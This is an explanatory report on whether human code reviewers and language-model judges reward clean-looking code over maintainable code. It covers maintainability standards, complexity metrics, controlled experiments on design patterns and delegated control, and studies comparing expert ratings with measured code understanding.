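# Do code reviewers and model judges reward code that looks clean over code that is maintainable?

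## What clean and maintainable mean for code, and how each is measured

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing code, often written by somebody else, to correct faults, add features or adapt it to new environments. Before a change joins a project's shared code, it usually goes through code review, in which another programmer reads it and either accepts it or asks for revisions. Language models now do some of this reading too. They score code, choose between versions of it, and provide feedback that developers use to train other models to write code. Both programmers and models judge the code when it is new, but the work of maintaining it comes later and often falls to other people.

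Programmers informally call code "clean" when it looks orderly, with sensible names, tidy layout, helpful comments and a recognisable structure. Whether reviewers and models that approve of clean-looking code are also approving of code that is easy to change depends on what "easy to change" means.

### Maintainability, readability and surface signals

ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard on software quality, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. The software-architecture project arc42 summarises this 2023 wording in its *ISO/IEC 25010*. *Maintainability*, an explanatory page on the ISO 25000 standards, adds that modifications may improve the product, correct it, or adapt it to a new environment or new requirements. It also divides maintainability into parts, including modularity, which means that a change to one component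 has little effect on the others, and analysability, which is how easily someone can work out what an intended change will affect.

This definition doesn't cover how code looks. It also depends on who maintains the code, so code full of payroll jargon may be maintainable for a payroll team but hard for others to maintain. Here, maintainability means how easily and safely someone can understand, correct and extend code later. The maintainer may be a coding agent, which is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps.

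The draft measurement standard from ISO/IEC (2026) includes two kinds of maintainability measure. Some require actual changes to the code, such as the time a modification took compared with the time expected, or the share of modifications that programmers finished on schedule without causing a failure. Others require only the code itself, such as the share of modules under a complexity threshold or the share that conform to coding rules. A team can do well on these without anyone having tried to change the code.

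Readability has a less settled meaning. Feitelson, in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, uses the word only for recognising tokens and structure, such as finding where a variable occurs or which loop is most deeply nested. Comprehension, in this usage, means understanding what the code does as a whole, well enough to explain it in abstract terms. Other researchers don't separate the two. Buse and Weimer, whose readability metric is often cited, asked people to score snippets by how easy they seemed to understand, which Feitelson considers closer to comprehensibility. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same judgement, links it to visible features such as line length and the number of loops, and notes that other discussions also include coding standards and maintainability itself. So a study of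 "readability" may have measured any of these. Scalabrino and colleagues, whose work Feitelson reports, distinguish perceived understanding, where people say they understood the code, from actual understanding, where they answer questions about it correctly. Feitelson thinks it debatable whether the questions they suggested reflect full understanding.

A surface signal is a feature visible on one reading: naming, comments, formatting, an extra layer of abstraction, or a design pattern (a named, reusable arrangement of classes or functions for a recurring problem). Surface signals may or may not accompany maintainability. A good variable name spares the next programmer the work of tracing values through a function. But a tidy-looking name can also mislead. Feitelson describes a listing in which a variable named `str`, short for "start", holds an array of integers, although `str` usually stands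 for a string of text.

### One function, two versions

Suppose a shop needs a function that adds up an order and takes ten per cent off for members. One programmer writes this:

```python
def calc(o):
    t = 0
    for i in o.items:
        t += i.price * i.quantity
    if o.customer.is_member:
        t = t * 0.9
    return t
```

Another programmer writes this:

```python
class MemberDiscount:
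    """Ten per cent off for members."""
    def apply(self, subtotal, customer):
        if customer.is_member:
            return subtotal * 0.9
        return subtotal

DISCOUNTS = [MemberDiscount()]

def order_total(order):
    """Return what the customer owes after every discount."""
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.quantity
    for discount in DISCOUNTS:
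        total = discount.apply(total, order.customer)
    return total
```

Both return the same number for every order. Most readers would probably call `order_total` cleaner because it uses full words for names, its comments state a purpose, and it handles the discount separately.

Then the shop decides that books no longer qualify for the member discount. In `calc`, the programmer moves the discount inside the loop, which handles each item, and adds a check for books. `order_total` separates adding up from discounting, so its discount class receives only the finished sum. The programmer has to change what `apply` receives, change the loop that calls it, and repeat the edit in every other discount class that colleagues have added by then.

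Now suppose the shop had asked instead for three more discounts on whole orders, for students, for first purchases and for large baskets. With `order_total`, each is a short class and an entry in the list, and nobody touches code that already works. With `calc`, each is another `if` in the same function, and a second shop with different discounts would need its own copy. Here the extra layer earns its keep. (At this size either change takes minutes, of course. The difference starts to matter when the discount classes sit in a dozen files.)

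*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case where the layer is useful. The task is to build a code-search tool that first handles only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. Logic hard-coded for one language has to be rewritten at both later steps, while an extensible parser interface avoids those rewrites. Google's guide for reviewers, in a copy hosted by Advinans, warns against the opposite mistake, over-engineering, where developers make code more generic than it needs to be or add functions the system doesn't currently need. Whether the layer in `order_total` is useful or over-engineered depends on what changes are requested later.

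### What a reviewer does

Google has published the steps of its code review process. The author uploads a patch (a set of proposed changes) with a description, and the review tool displays a diff, which marks what differs from the existing code. One or more reviewers comment on it, and the author revises and uploads again. This repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

Google requires three kinds of approval for a code change, though one person often gives them all. A peer checks that the code is correct and comprehensible. An engineer certified in the programming language checks that it follows good style and practice. Google calls this certification "readability", which is a separate meaning of the word. An owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there, asking questions such as "Will this code be easy or difficult to maintain?" The maintainer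 of an open-source project has a comparable role, as the person responsible for the project who decides what to merge.

Some reviewers do ask about maintenance, but they judge it mainly by reading the code. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells them to read every changed line, and it makes running the change optional when a stakeholder review also takes place. Google's steps don't include attempting a further change on top of the new code. Google does suggest finding a reviewer who may later have to maintain or use the code, which gives that person a stake in whether it is maintainable. It also asks reviewers to defer to the author's approach unless an alternative would improve comprehension or functionality, so an approval may mean only that the design is acceptable.

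### Model judges and reward models

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade code. In the account given by He, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *From Code to Courtroom*, the judge receives the code, the criteria (such as correctness or readability) and sometimes a reference solution. It returns a verdict, and optionally an explanation and suggestions for improvement. As *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) describes it, the experimenter combines the programming task, the candidate code and an instruction to judge into a single prompt.

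In single-score judging, the model rates one answer, usually with a number or a category, while in pairwise judging it picks the better of two. Pairwise judging is open to position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Experimenters can check for this bias by swapping the two answers and asking again, as in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025).

Either format can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the rubric is usually in the prompt, along with a numerical scale or a choice of two verdicts. A rubric for the shop's function might give four points for correct totals, three for naming and comments, and three for ease of extension. The judge would have to score ease of extension by reading the same code,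 without seeing anyone try to extend it.

A reward model also produces a score, but its developers train it for that purpose, so that the score can stand in for human preference. The training data are pairs of answers to the same request, with one of each pair labelled as preferred. In the usual recipe the model gives answers *a* and *b* the scores *r(a)* and *r(b)*, and the probability that *a* is the preferred one is taken to be

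$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training then adjusts the model to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible. The finished model can pick the best of several candidate programs, or it can be used to train another model, whose code can then reflect the same preferences.

The source of the labels therefore matters. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 pairs covering five criteria, one of which combines readability and maintainability. They mined preferences from single-file commits that GitHub projects had merged. A merged commit is decent evidence that somebody wanted the change, but it doesn't record how much work the next change took. They evaluate reward models by preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred version higher. This measures agreement with the labels.

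### Numbers computed from the text

A static metric is a number that a tool computes from code without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which measures the amount of decision logic in a function. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, draw the function as a graph whose nodes are statements or expressions and whose edges are the possible steps between them. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is

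$$v(G) = e - n + 2$$

Their worked example, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, has 15 edges and 14 nodes, so its complexity is 3. When every decision has two outcomes, complexity is the number of decisions plus one. The function `calc` has a loop and an `if`, so it scores 3. The function `order_total` has two loops, so it also scores 3, and `apply` has one `if`, so it scores 2. A tool that averages over functions would report 3 for the plain version and 2.5 for the layered one. Neither score reflects the problem with the books, and the tool would rate the layered version as slightly simpler even though it contains one more decision in total.

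McCabe originally proposed a cyclomatic complexity limit of 10 per function, and some organisations have used 15. Such limits encourage developers to find workarounds. Watson and McCabe describe a developer who reported a "modified" complexity, which was the complexity divided by the number of branches in multiway decisions. A module with a complexity of 90 could drop to 10 by that measure if someone added a ten-branch statement that did nothing.

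The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity, lines of code and Halstead volume (a size measure based on the operators and operands in the code) into one figure. Microsoft's *Code metrics* rescales it to run from 0 to 100 and colours scores of 20 or more green. *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (Van Deursen, 2014) recounts how Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister had engineers rate the maintainability of a number of Hewlett-Packard systems of 1,000 to 10,000 lines, computed 40 metrics, and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. The index therefore predicts engineers' opinions and was not derived from the cost of maintenance. Van Deursen adds that its components all rise with the size of the code, so counting lines would give much the same information more simply.

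More specialised metrics measure nesting, duplication and class design, and Orlanski and colleagues point out that each captures only part of what goes wrong as code grows. Any of them could track how much effort it takes to change code, but establishing that requires comparing their scores with the measured effort of making changes.

### What a decisive test would need

To find out whether reviewers or model judges reward code that looks clean over code that is maintainable, an experimenter needs to vary the code's appearance in a controlled way, collect their ratings, and measure how much effort the same code takes to change later.

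The controlled difference requires two versions that behave identically and differ in only one surface signal. The shop's two functions don't meet this requirement because they differ in names, comments and structure, so a preference for `order_total` could come from any of these. Feitelson advises controlling every aspect of readability that is not under study. Giving `calc` better variable names and changing nothing else would make a fair pair, and so would adding the discount class while keeping the names and comments fixed.

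A reviewer or model judge then scores both versions or chooses between them, without knowing what changes will follow.

To measure how hard code is to change, experimenters give programmers or coding agents downstream tasks, which are later changes that build on the existing code, and record whether they succeed, how long they take and what they break. Feitelson offers several cautions about choosing these tasks. Programmers can find some faults, such as a missing null check, by scanning the text, so a correction task should involve an error of meaning, such as a call to the wrong helper function. Extension tasks usually need at least a whole class, and in real work a module or a complete system. Telling participants to edit one given function removes the work of finding the right place and judging what else the change will affect. Time and errors may also reflect different difficulties,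 which is a reason to report them separately.

Experimenters need to choose the changes they test as carefully as they choose the code. The rule about books favours `calc` and the three new discounts favour `order_total`, so testing only one of these changes largely decides the result in advance. Taking changes from a project's real history would help, as would having them written by someone who has not seen the two versions.

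Studies that do only part of this are still informative, but they support narrower conclusions. If an experimenter varies the code's surface and collects ratings but never has anyone change the code, the result shows that surface affects approval. It does not show that the approval is mistaken, because better names might make the next change easier. If an experimenter measures only the later changes, the result shows how much effort they took, but not whether a reviewer would have predicted it. If the code samples differ in many ways at once, comparing ratings with effort can show whether the two agree, but not which feature influenced the raters.

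## Design patterns tested on programmers who had to change the code

Programmers who use a design pattern usually accept more structure now to make later changes easier, as the programmer who wrote `order_total` did by adding a discount class. Three experiments published between 2001 and 2004 tested whether the extra structure helps. In each, researchers gave different programmers versions of the same program with or without the extra structure, then recorded how long they took to change the code and whether the changes worked. The extra structure halved the time in some cases and more than doubled it in others, depending on the pattern, the change and the programmer. The presence of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that code will be easy to maintain.

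All three experiments measured the cost of later changes, and none asked reviewers to score the two versions beforehand.

### The original experiment, on paper

*A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 2001) describes the first experiment, held in Munich in November 1997 with 29 professional software engineers. They averaged 4.1 years in the job and 2.4 years of C++ experience, and about half already knew something about design patterns. The engineers read the programs on paper and wrote their changes by hand, with no time limit.

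The experiment used four small C++ programs. Each had a version with a design pattern and a simpler version that did the same job with only the flexibility the job needed. Every participant worked on all four programs, two in each style. They did two on the first morning, took a course on patterns, and did the other two the next afternoon, so the researchers could compare people with and without training. Participants knew that the experiment was about the usefulness of patterns, but not that each program had two versions.

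The researchers divided the time needed for a change into understanding the task, finding the relevant code, understanding that code, working out the change and writing it. A pattern may reduce the time spent writing but increase the time spent understanding. For each task, they recorded in advance which effect they expected to be larger.

The Observer pattern lets parts of a program sign up to receive updates, so the part that holds the data needs no built-in list of recipients. The test program sent stock trades to displays, and participants' first task was to add a second display. With Observer this takes one call to a `subscribe` function, while in the simpler version the programmer adds a variable for the new display and code to update it. Before the course, people given the Observer version took 46.6 minutes on average, and those given the simpler version took 18.5. After the course,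 the averages were 20.0 and 16.2 minutes. Most of the work was finding out how the displays got their data, and either edit was small after that.

The second task was to let the program accept new displays while it was running. Observer already allows this, so participants given the Observer version only had to realise that the code needed no change. They took 15.3 minutes, compared with 21.4 for those who had to build the mechanism. Prechelt and colleagues call this task "clearly unfair", and it has the same bias as asking only for more whole-order discounts in the shop example.

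The Decorator pattern adds a function to an object by wrapping it in another object. The program here was a communication channel with optional logging, compression and encryption. The simpler version was a single class with an on/off flag for each option, and the Decorator version had a separate wrapper class for each. In a Python sketch (the experiment used C++), a programmer would create a channel like this:

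```python
# Simpler version: one class with flags
channel = Channel(compress=True, encrypt=True)

# Decorator version: each wrapper adds one function
channel = Compressing(Encrypting(Channel()))
```

Adding a new option, error correction, took 28.8 minutes with Decorator and 46.2 with flags. Nobody in the Decorator groups made an error, while 13 of the 15 people who worked with flags did. Those using flags had to insert the new step at the correct points in a sequence of `if` statements, whereas the Decorator groups could write one new class. Training made no real difference. This is the clearest case of a pattern helping even though the program didn't need all the flexibility it provided.

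Using the Decorator classes was harder than extending them. When asked to create a channel with both compression and encryption, people given the flags version took 3.0 minutes and made no errors. People given the Decorator version took 6.4 minutes, and six of 14 got it wrong, because they had to work out how to nest the wrappers. In the sketch, swapping the wrappers would encrypt the data first, and encrypted data hardly compresses. The researchers point out that a helper function that builds common combinations would fix this without changing the design. A third task, tracing when a `reset` call would fail, took only about five minutes and gave no clear result.

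Visitor, a more complicated pattern, moves an operation such as printing out of the classes that hold the data and into its own class. The program stored logical formulas such as "A and not B" as trees of objects, and participants had to add code to determine whether a formula was true. With Visitor, they could write one new class modelled on the existing printing classes, while in the simpler version they had to add a method to each kind of formula. After the course, the Visitor group was slower, taking 42.4 minutes against 29.5. Before the course, it had been slightly faster, at 47.1 against 52.2, though that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that untrained participants simply imitated the existing visitors without analysing them. They rated the overall effect as neutral and discarded a second task on this program because most participants had misunderstood the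 instructions.

The last pattern, Abstract Factory, gathers the code that creates a family of related objects into one class. In a small graphics library, adding support for a plotter took 37.5 minutes with the pattern and 32.0 without, but this difference may also be due to chance. Before the change, the two versions were nearly the same length, at 682 and 663 lines.

Prechelt and colleagues conclude that a pattern is a good default when in doubt. They report positive effects in most of their nine tasks, but they count an effect as positive if the pattern adds flexibility without taking more time. On speed alone, the results are closer to even. Work with patterns was clearly faster for choosing displays at runtime and adding error correction, and clearly slower for adding a display and assembling a channel. They also favor patterns by default because unexpected requirements often turn up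 later. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about software projects in general, and the experiment deliberately left such requirements out.

### The same programs with a compiler

A few years later, Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*. The 44 paid participants were 39 professionals from 11 companies and five students. The programs were the same apart from small corrections, and the same person taught the course. This time participants wrote, compiled and tested real code, and the system saved a copy of their work each time they compiled.

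The researchers excluded one participant who did the tasks out of order and four whose C++ was too weak to give meaningful results. They scored each solution from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it ran and gave the right output, whether or not it used the pattern. The table gives the average minutes and scores for six of the eight tasks, with the pattern version first in each pair.

| Pattern and change | Minutes before course | Minutes after course | Score before course | Score after course |
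|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer: add a display | 22 / 14 | 14 / 26 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.9 |
| Observer: choose displays at runtime | 36 / 31 | 15 / 50 | 5.0 / 4.4 | 4.9 / 4.4 |
| Visitor: evaluate formulas | 108 / 129 | 99 / 86 | 3.5 / 3.9 | 3.0 / 4.6 |
| Decorator: add error correction | 65 / 63 | 33 / 69 | 5.0 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 4.4 |
| Decorator: trace states, assemble a channel | 33 / 15 | 20 / 19 | 4.9 / 4.4 | 4.9 / 5.0 |
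| Abstract Factory: add a plotter | 78 / 91 | 127 / 105 | 5.0 / 3.7 | 4.7 / 4.7 |

To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the course, they fitted a model for each task *t*:

$$\log(\text{expected time}) = \alpha_t + \beta_t P + \delta_t(1-P)C + \gamma_t PC$$

*P* is 1 for the pattern version and 0 for the simpler one, and *C* is 1 after the course and 0 before it. The ratio of time on the pattern version to time on the simpler one is therefore $e^{\beta_t}$ before the course and $e^{\beta_t+\gamma_t-\delta_t}$ after it. The model includes only solutions that scored 4 or 5, so its percentages differ slightly from those calculated from the table.

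After the course, people given the Observer version added a display 48% faster than people given the simpler version, whereas in the original experiment they were 23% slower. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 73% faster to no difference. Before the course, the Observer group was 52% slower, mostly because one person didn't understand Observer and built an equivalent mechanism from scratch.

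After the course, programmers with the Observer version were 72% faster than those with the simpler version at adding a way to choose displays at runtime. The task was fairer this time because both groups had to write code that asked the user which displays to show. Nobody with the simpler version made it easy to add another display. Their code only offered a choice among the existing displays, which was enough to pass but would leave more work for whoever had to add the next one.

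The result for Visitor changed in the opposite direction, from neutral to harmful. The saved copies help explain the low scores. Only three of 12 people used the Visitor pattern before the course and four of ten after it, and only one of those four succeeded. Those who didn't use it added the new operation directly to the formula classes, although the program contained two working visitors they could have copied. That approach could pass the tests, but it leaves printing and evaluation organised differently. Some of the difficulty came from recursion (functions that call themselves), which many participants struggled with and both versions needed for the tree of formulas. The group with the simpler version still did better. A reviewer of the original program would have seen a properly documented textbook Visitor and had little reason to expect that most of the next programmers would work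 around it.

The main benefit of Decorator appeared again, but only with training. After the course, people with Decorator added error correction 49% faster than people with the flags version. Before the course there was no clear difference in speed, whereas the original experiment had found a large advantage with or without training. Everyone with Decorator got a perfect score on this task both before and after the course. The second task, which combined tracing the channel's states with assembling a channel, took untrained people about twice as long with Decorator as with flags, and trained people about the same time with either. Wrapper-order errors had been common when participants worked on paper, but scores here were high, perhaps because participants could run their code.

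For Abstract Factory, both experiments found little difference in time between the versions. Among people given the pattern version, those who worked on it after the course took 62% longer than those who worked on it before. This doesn't mean that the pattern version took 62% longer than the simpler code, because both groups used the pattern version. Vokáč and colleagues suggest that the course was too short and that people tried to use a pattern they only half understood.

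They conclude that nobody can call design patterns good or bad in general. They think Observer and Decorator are intuitive enough to do little harm even when maintainers don't fully understand them, while Visitor can confuse people even when a designer has used it properly. The replication deserves more weight than the original because its participants had to produce code that ran. But only five of its 20 predictions gave statistically significant results in either direction, and single participants shifted some of the averages a lot. The reversal on Observer is also a good reason not to judge any one pattern from an experiment of this size.

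### Delegated and centralized control

Named patterns are one way to spread work across classes. More broadly, object-oriented designers tend to prefer delegated control, in which many classes each handle a small part of the job, over centralized control, in which one class makes most of the decisions. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) compared the two styles in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*, using two Java designs for a coffee machine.

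The designs appear in Arisholm's lecture slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*. In the centralized design, the front panel stores every drink's price and ingredients and contains the logic for making it. In the delegated design, the front panel calls a product object, which stores its own price and recipe, and the recipe controls what the dispensers release. Wang and Arisholm (2007) used the same system in *The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software*. They say the two versions had similar coding styles, naming and amounts of comments, which removes several of the differences that make `calc` and `order_total` a poor pair for an experiment.

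Expert opinion clearly favoured delegation. The slides quote Rebecca Wirfs-Brock, an authority on object-oriented design, as saying that a delegated architecture "feels like object design at its best". Alistair Cockburn, another design expert, described the delegated coffee machine as robust with respect to change. Arisholm, Sjøberg and Jørgensen (2001), who ran an earlier experiment on the same question, note in *Assessing the Changeability of two Object-Oriented Design Alternatives* that the delegated version would also be considered good under published design principles, and the centralized one bad. This approval can be weighed against the measured drawbacks of delegation, but it doesn't come from blind ratings, and the experts were partly stating a general view of design.

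Arisholm and Sjøberg hired 99 consultants for a day (31 junior, 32 intermediate and 36 senior) and recruited 59 students. They randomly assigned people within each experience level to a design. Everyone first did the same unrelated programming task as a measure of skill. Participants then made four changes to the coffee machine, each building on the last: a coin-return button, bouillon as a new drink, a check that the ingredients were available, and an option for customers to mix their own drink.

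Senior consultants needed less time with the delegated design. Junior consultants and undergraduates had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralized one. Wang and Arisholm report that intermediate consultants also found the centralized design easier to maintain. On average, the delegated design took more time and led to more defects. Arisholm concludes that only the seniors seemed to have the skill to benefit from it.

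Wang and Arisholm added 66 students from another university to the 59 from the 2004 experiment. The new students made the first three changes in reverse order, hardest first. On the final change, the mix-your-own drink, 69% of the original students got it right with the centralized design and 25% with the delegated one, after adjustment for skill. In the hardest-first group, the figures were 18% and 8%. Among students who succeeded, the time taken didn't differ significantly between designs, so measuring only that time would have missed the delegated design's lower success rate.

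These researchers' explanation is that inexperienced programmers follow code step by step, which is harder when each step sits in a different class, while experienced programmers recognise structures they have met before and can skip much of the tracing. If so, helping people see the structure should make the code easier to change, and some evidence suggests that it does. Prechelt (1997) had 74 students modify programs that contained design patterns. Those whose code came with explicit notes on the patterns worked faster and made fewer errors, though the effects were weak. Working in pairs also helped on the delegated coffee machine, where *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007) found 48% more correct solutions from pairs than from individuals, with most of the benefit going to juniors. Across both designs,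 however, pairs used 84% more working time in total than individuals did.

A senior reviewer may therefore find a delegated design easy to change and approve it in good faith, while the junior colleague who inherits it can't make the next change work. Arisholm and Sjøberg warn that "expert" designs may be unmanageable for less skilled maintainers. None of these experiments tested coding agents, so the results don't show whether an agent would behave more like the seniors or the juniors.

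### Whether small programs hide the benefit of patterns

These programs may have been too small for patterns to be worthwhile. The longest had 683 lines and the coffee machine only about 400. A person can find every relevant `if` statement in a program that short by reading all of it. In a large system, finding them may be most of the work, so keeping a decision in one place should save more effort. Patterns are also supposed to prove useful over years of changes, but participants in the two pattern experiments made only one or two changes to each program. Vokáč and colleagues add that maintainers with more experience of patterns would probably benefit more than their participants did.

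These are reasonable arguments against using the experiments to dismiss patterns. But other parts of the set-up probably made patterns look better than they would in ordinary work. Many of the tasks required just the sort of change that the pattern supports, and Prechelt and colleagues acknowledge that real changes rarely centre on a pattern so closely. Most of the features that participants had to add resembled something already in the code, which they could copy. The programs were better documented than many real ones. Participants also did half of the work within hours of a course on patterns.

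A pattern's drawbacks could also grow with program size. Following a request through four classes is a nuisance in a coffee-machine program and could be much worse in a system with hundreds of classes. Vokáč and colleagues expect program size to change how large the effects are but not their direction, because big changes are often made up of small ones. They also call for experiments on software of a more realistic size.

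The coffee machine task is a limited test of whether the benefit of delegation comes with later changes. Its four changes built on one another, so people had already spent time in the code by the last one. The original students still did much worse with delegation on that change. But four changes in a day can't show what happens over years of maintenance, and the seniors' results leave open the possibility that delegation helps a team that knows the code well.

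So the objection leaves the average benefit of patterns in large systems uncertain. Even a large average benefit would not help a reviewer much in judging a particular patch. In the same few hundred lines of code, Decorator made it easier to add an option but, at least for untrained people, harder to assemble a channel. To predict which effect will matter, the reviewer needs to know what changes are coming and who will make them.

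## Whether people's ratings of code match measured understanding and effort

Reviewers seldom know which changes are coming or who will make them, so they have to judge code by how easy it seems to work with. That would be good enough if their impressions matched the difficulty other people later had. Researchers have checked parts of this relationship. Some collected many expert opinions, some compared opinions or metrics with tests of understanding, and one team interviewed programmers who were maintaining systems that experts had assessed. Impressions carry some information about code, but experts often disagree with each other, and people who say they understand a piece of code are quite often wrong.

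### Expert ratings of 519 classes

For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner asked 70 professionals to judge Java classes from five open-source and four commercial projects. The participants were quality analysts, researchers and engineers involved in maintaining software, at companies including BMW, Facebook and Oracle. An online tool showed them one class at a time with five statements: that the code was easy to read, that its meaning was clear, that it was complex, that it needed splitting up, and that it was maintainable overall. They rated each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option.

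The researchers defined maintainability as the estimated future effort of maintaining a class, so every overall rating was a forecast, and nobody went on to change the classes. The researchers chose old releases of some projects, such as a 2010 version of the diagram tool ArgoUML, so that others could later compare the forecasts with the effort that maintenance actually took. That comparison would answer much of the question here, but the dataset contains only the forecasts.

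The experts submitted 1,976 ratings, and 519 classes received at least three valid ones. When two experts rated the same class, they differed on at least one of the five statements 73.4% of the time. Many of these differences were minor, such as one expert agreeing strongly and the other weakly. But in 17.2% of pairs, the differences totaled more than five points, an average of over one point per statement on a scale from 1 to 4. Two experts gave nearly opposite answers about one class, which had some support for both ratings because it mixed simple and complex methods and had unhelpful variable names but good documentation.

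Within one company, serious disagreement fell to 9.9% of pairs, which could mean that colleagues come to share a standard, but other groups of participants showed no such effect. Schnappinger and colleagues suggest that personal preference may explain most of the disagreement, or that engineers judge code from an unfamiliar industry differently.

An algorithm combined the experts' ratings into one label per class by estimating how reliable each expert was and which answer was most likely to be right. It labeled 78% of the classes maintainable. Pooling opinions reduces the influence of any one person's taste, a benefit that projects with one reviewer per patch don't get. But it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

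The experts seem to have considered more than tidiness. The researchers defined readability as how easily someone can parse the text, given features such as indentation, line length and identifier length. They defined understandability as how easily someone can tell what the code is for and where a change should go. Of the four specific qualities, understandability had the strongest correlation with the overall verdict, at 0.80, but the other three were close behind, at 0.72 to 0.74 in absolute value. Understandability also ranked first under several other statistical methods. However, each expert gave all five answers about a class together, so a good first impression could have made all of them more favorable. The understandability ratings are also only the experts' opinions, because nobody tested whether they had understood the class.

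### Code that engineers find beautiful

Maikantis, Natsiou and colleagues (2025), in *Code Beauty is in the Eye of the Beholder*, studied an even quicker judgement, the first impression that code makes. One of them wrote 20 Java snippets that did the same job in different ways, and ten professional engineers ranked them from most to least beautiful. Using the same function throughout was a good choice because nobody could prefer a snippet for doing something more useful, but the snippets still differed in logic, layout and comments all at once.

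The engineers' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.485, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The paper's abstract describes their perceptions as inconsistent, while its discussion describes the agreement as moderate. "Moderate" is the better description because all ten engineers ranked the same two snippets in the bottom half.

The researchers then looked for metrics that predicted a snippet's average rank. Their Code Beauty Model contains 15, covering layout, style, wording and structure, and five of them proved useful. Engineers preferred snippets in which comments took up more of the text. They liked snippets less if they had more than about four conditionals and loops, or more code smells (signs of poor design, such as an overlong method). They also preferred snippets with lower regularity, which measures how evenly the lines align and are spaced, although the paper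 advises practitioners to write regular code. The fifth metric, simplicity, also measures layout and falls as code gains blank lines and levels of indentation. A model using these five metrics explained 95% of the variation in average rank, but it was fitted to only 20 snippets, so it may do much worse on new code.

To connect beauty with maintainability, Maikantis and colleagues computed the same five metrics for about 21,000 classes from 11 open-source projects and compared them with four static metrics. These were lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, coupling (how many methods a class calls) and lack of cohesion (how many pairs of its methods share no data). Classes with the features that engineers favoured were generally smaller, less complex and less coupled. On average, simplicity correlated at −0.92 with lines of code, and the number of conditionals correlated at 0.83 with cyclomatic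 complexity.

Both correlations result partly from how the measures are defined. Cyclomatic complexity is mostly a count of conditionals, and a longer class nearly always has more blank lines, which lower its simplicity score. Nobody ranked these 21,000 classes for beauty or tried to change them. The researchers linked opinions to a few visible features in 20 snippets, then linked those features to size and complexity in other code. They conclude that an engineer's first look can be a "quite reliable" guide to quality if the code follows basic formatting standards. To show that for maintainability, they would need to time people changing the code that the engineers ranked and control for size, because a bigger class has more room for smells and takes longer to read.

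### When people think they have understood

Understanding is easier to test than years of maintenance, and programmers have to understand code before they can safely change it. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) gave 63 people up to eight Java methods each, drawn from 50 in ten well-known systems. Thirteen of the participants were professional developers, and most of the others were students. They could look up other code in the system and search the web, as they would at work.

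Each person read a method until they could click either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". If they claimed to understand, the tool hid the code and asked three questions. One was about the meaning of a name in the method, such as what an abbreviation stood for. The others were about the purpose of a call to the system's own code and the purpose of an outside component. The researchers combined correctness and speed into a score between 0 and 1:

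$$\text{timed understanding} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{time taken}}{\text{longest time taken}}\right)$$

Anyone who gave up on a method scored 0 for it. In about 69% of the 444 attempts, people said they had understood the method. In nearly three in ten of those cases, or about 20% of all attempts, they then got at least two of the three questions wrong.

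Scalabrino and colleagues give four lines of Java as an example of code that is easy to read but hard to understand. The code creates a web client, fetches a cookie for an address, logs it and adds it to a request. The names are clear and the lines are short, so the code would score well on readability metrics. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error. A reviewer could approve these lines in a few seconds without noticing there was anything to check.

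The experiment's main purpose was to test whether any of 121 metrics could predict understanding, including cyclomatic complexity, line length, the quality of names and comments, and the reader's own experience. After dropping near-duplicates, the researchers tested 73 metrics using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. No metric's correlation with any measure of perceived or tested understanding reached 0.3 in size, and 51 metrics stayed below 0.1 on every measure. People were slightly less likely to say they understood code with long lines. The strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.16, for textual coherence, which measures how much vocabulary neighbouring blocks of code share. The researchers had expected more coherence to help, but it was associated with slightly worse answers.

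Combining metrics worked a little better, but the best model for predicting whether someone would get at least two questions right was still wrong a third of the time. This is partly because understanding depends on the reader. Scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, so a metric computed from the code alone could not predict them well.

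The test may also partly explain these weak results, since three questions measure understanding only roughly. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) still say that metrics often correlate poorly with measured comprehension and that machine-learning models have limited accuracy. They argue that noise in the human data makes the models less accurate. If so, some metrics may be better than they look, but nobody can yet use them to check a reviewer's opinion of a particular method.

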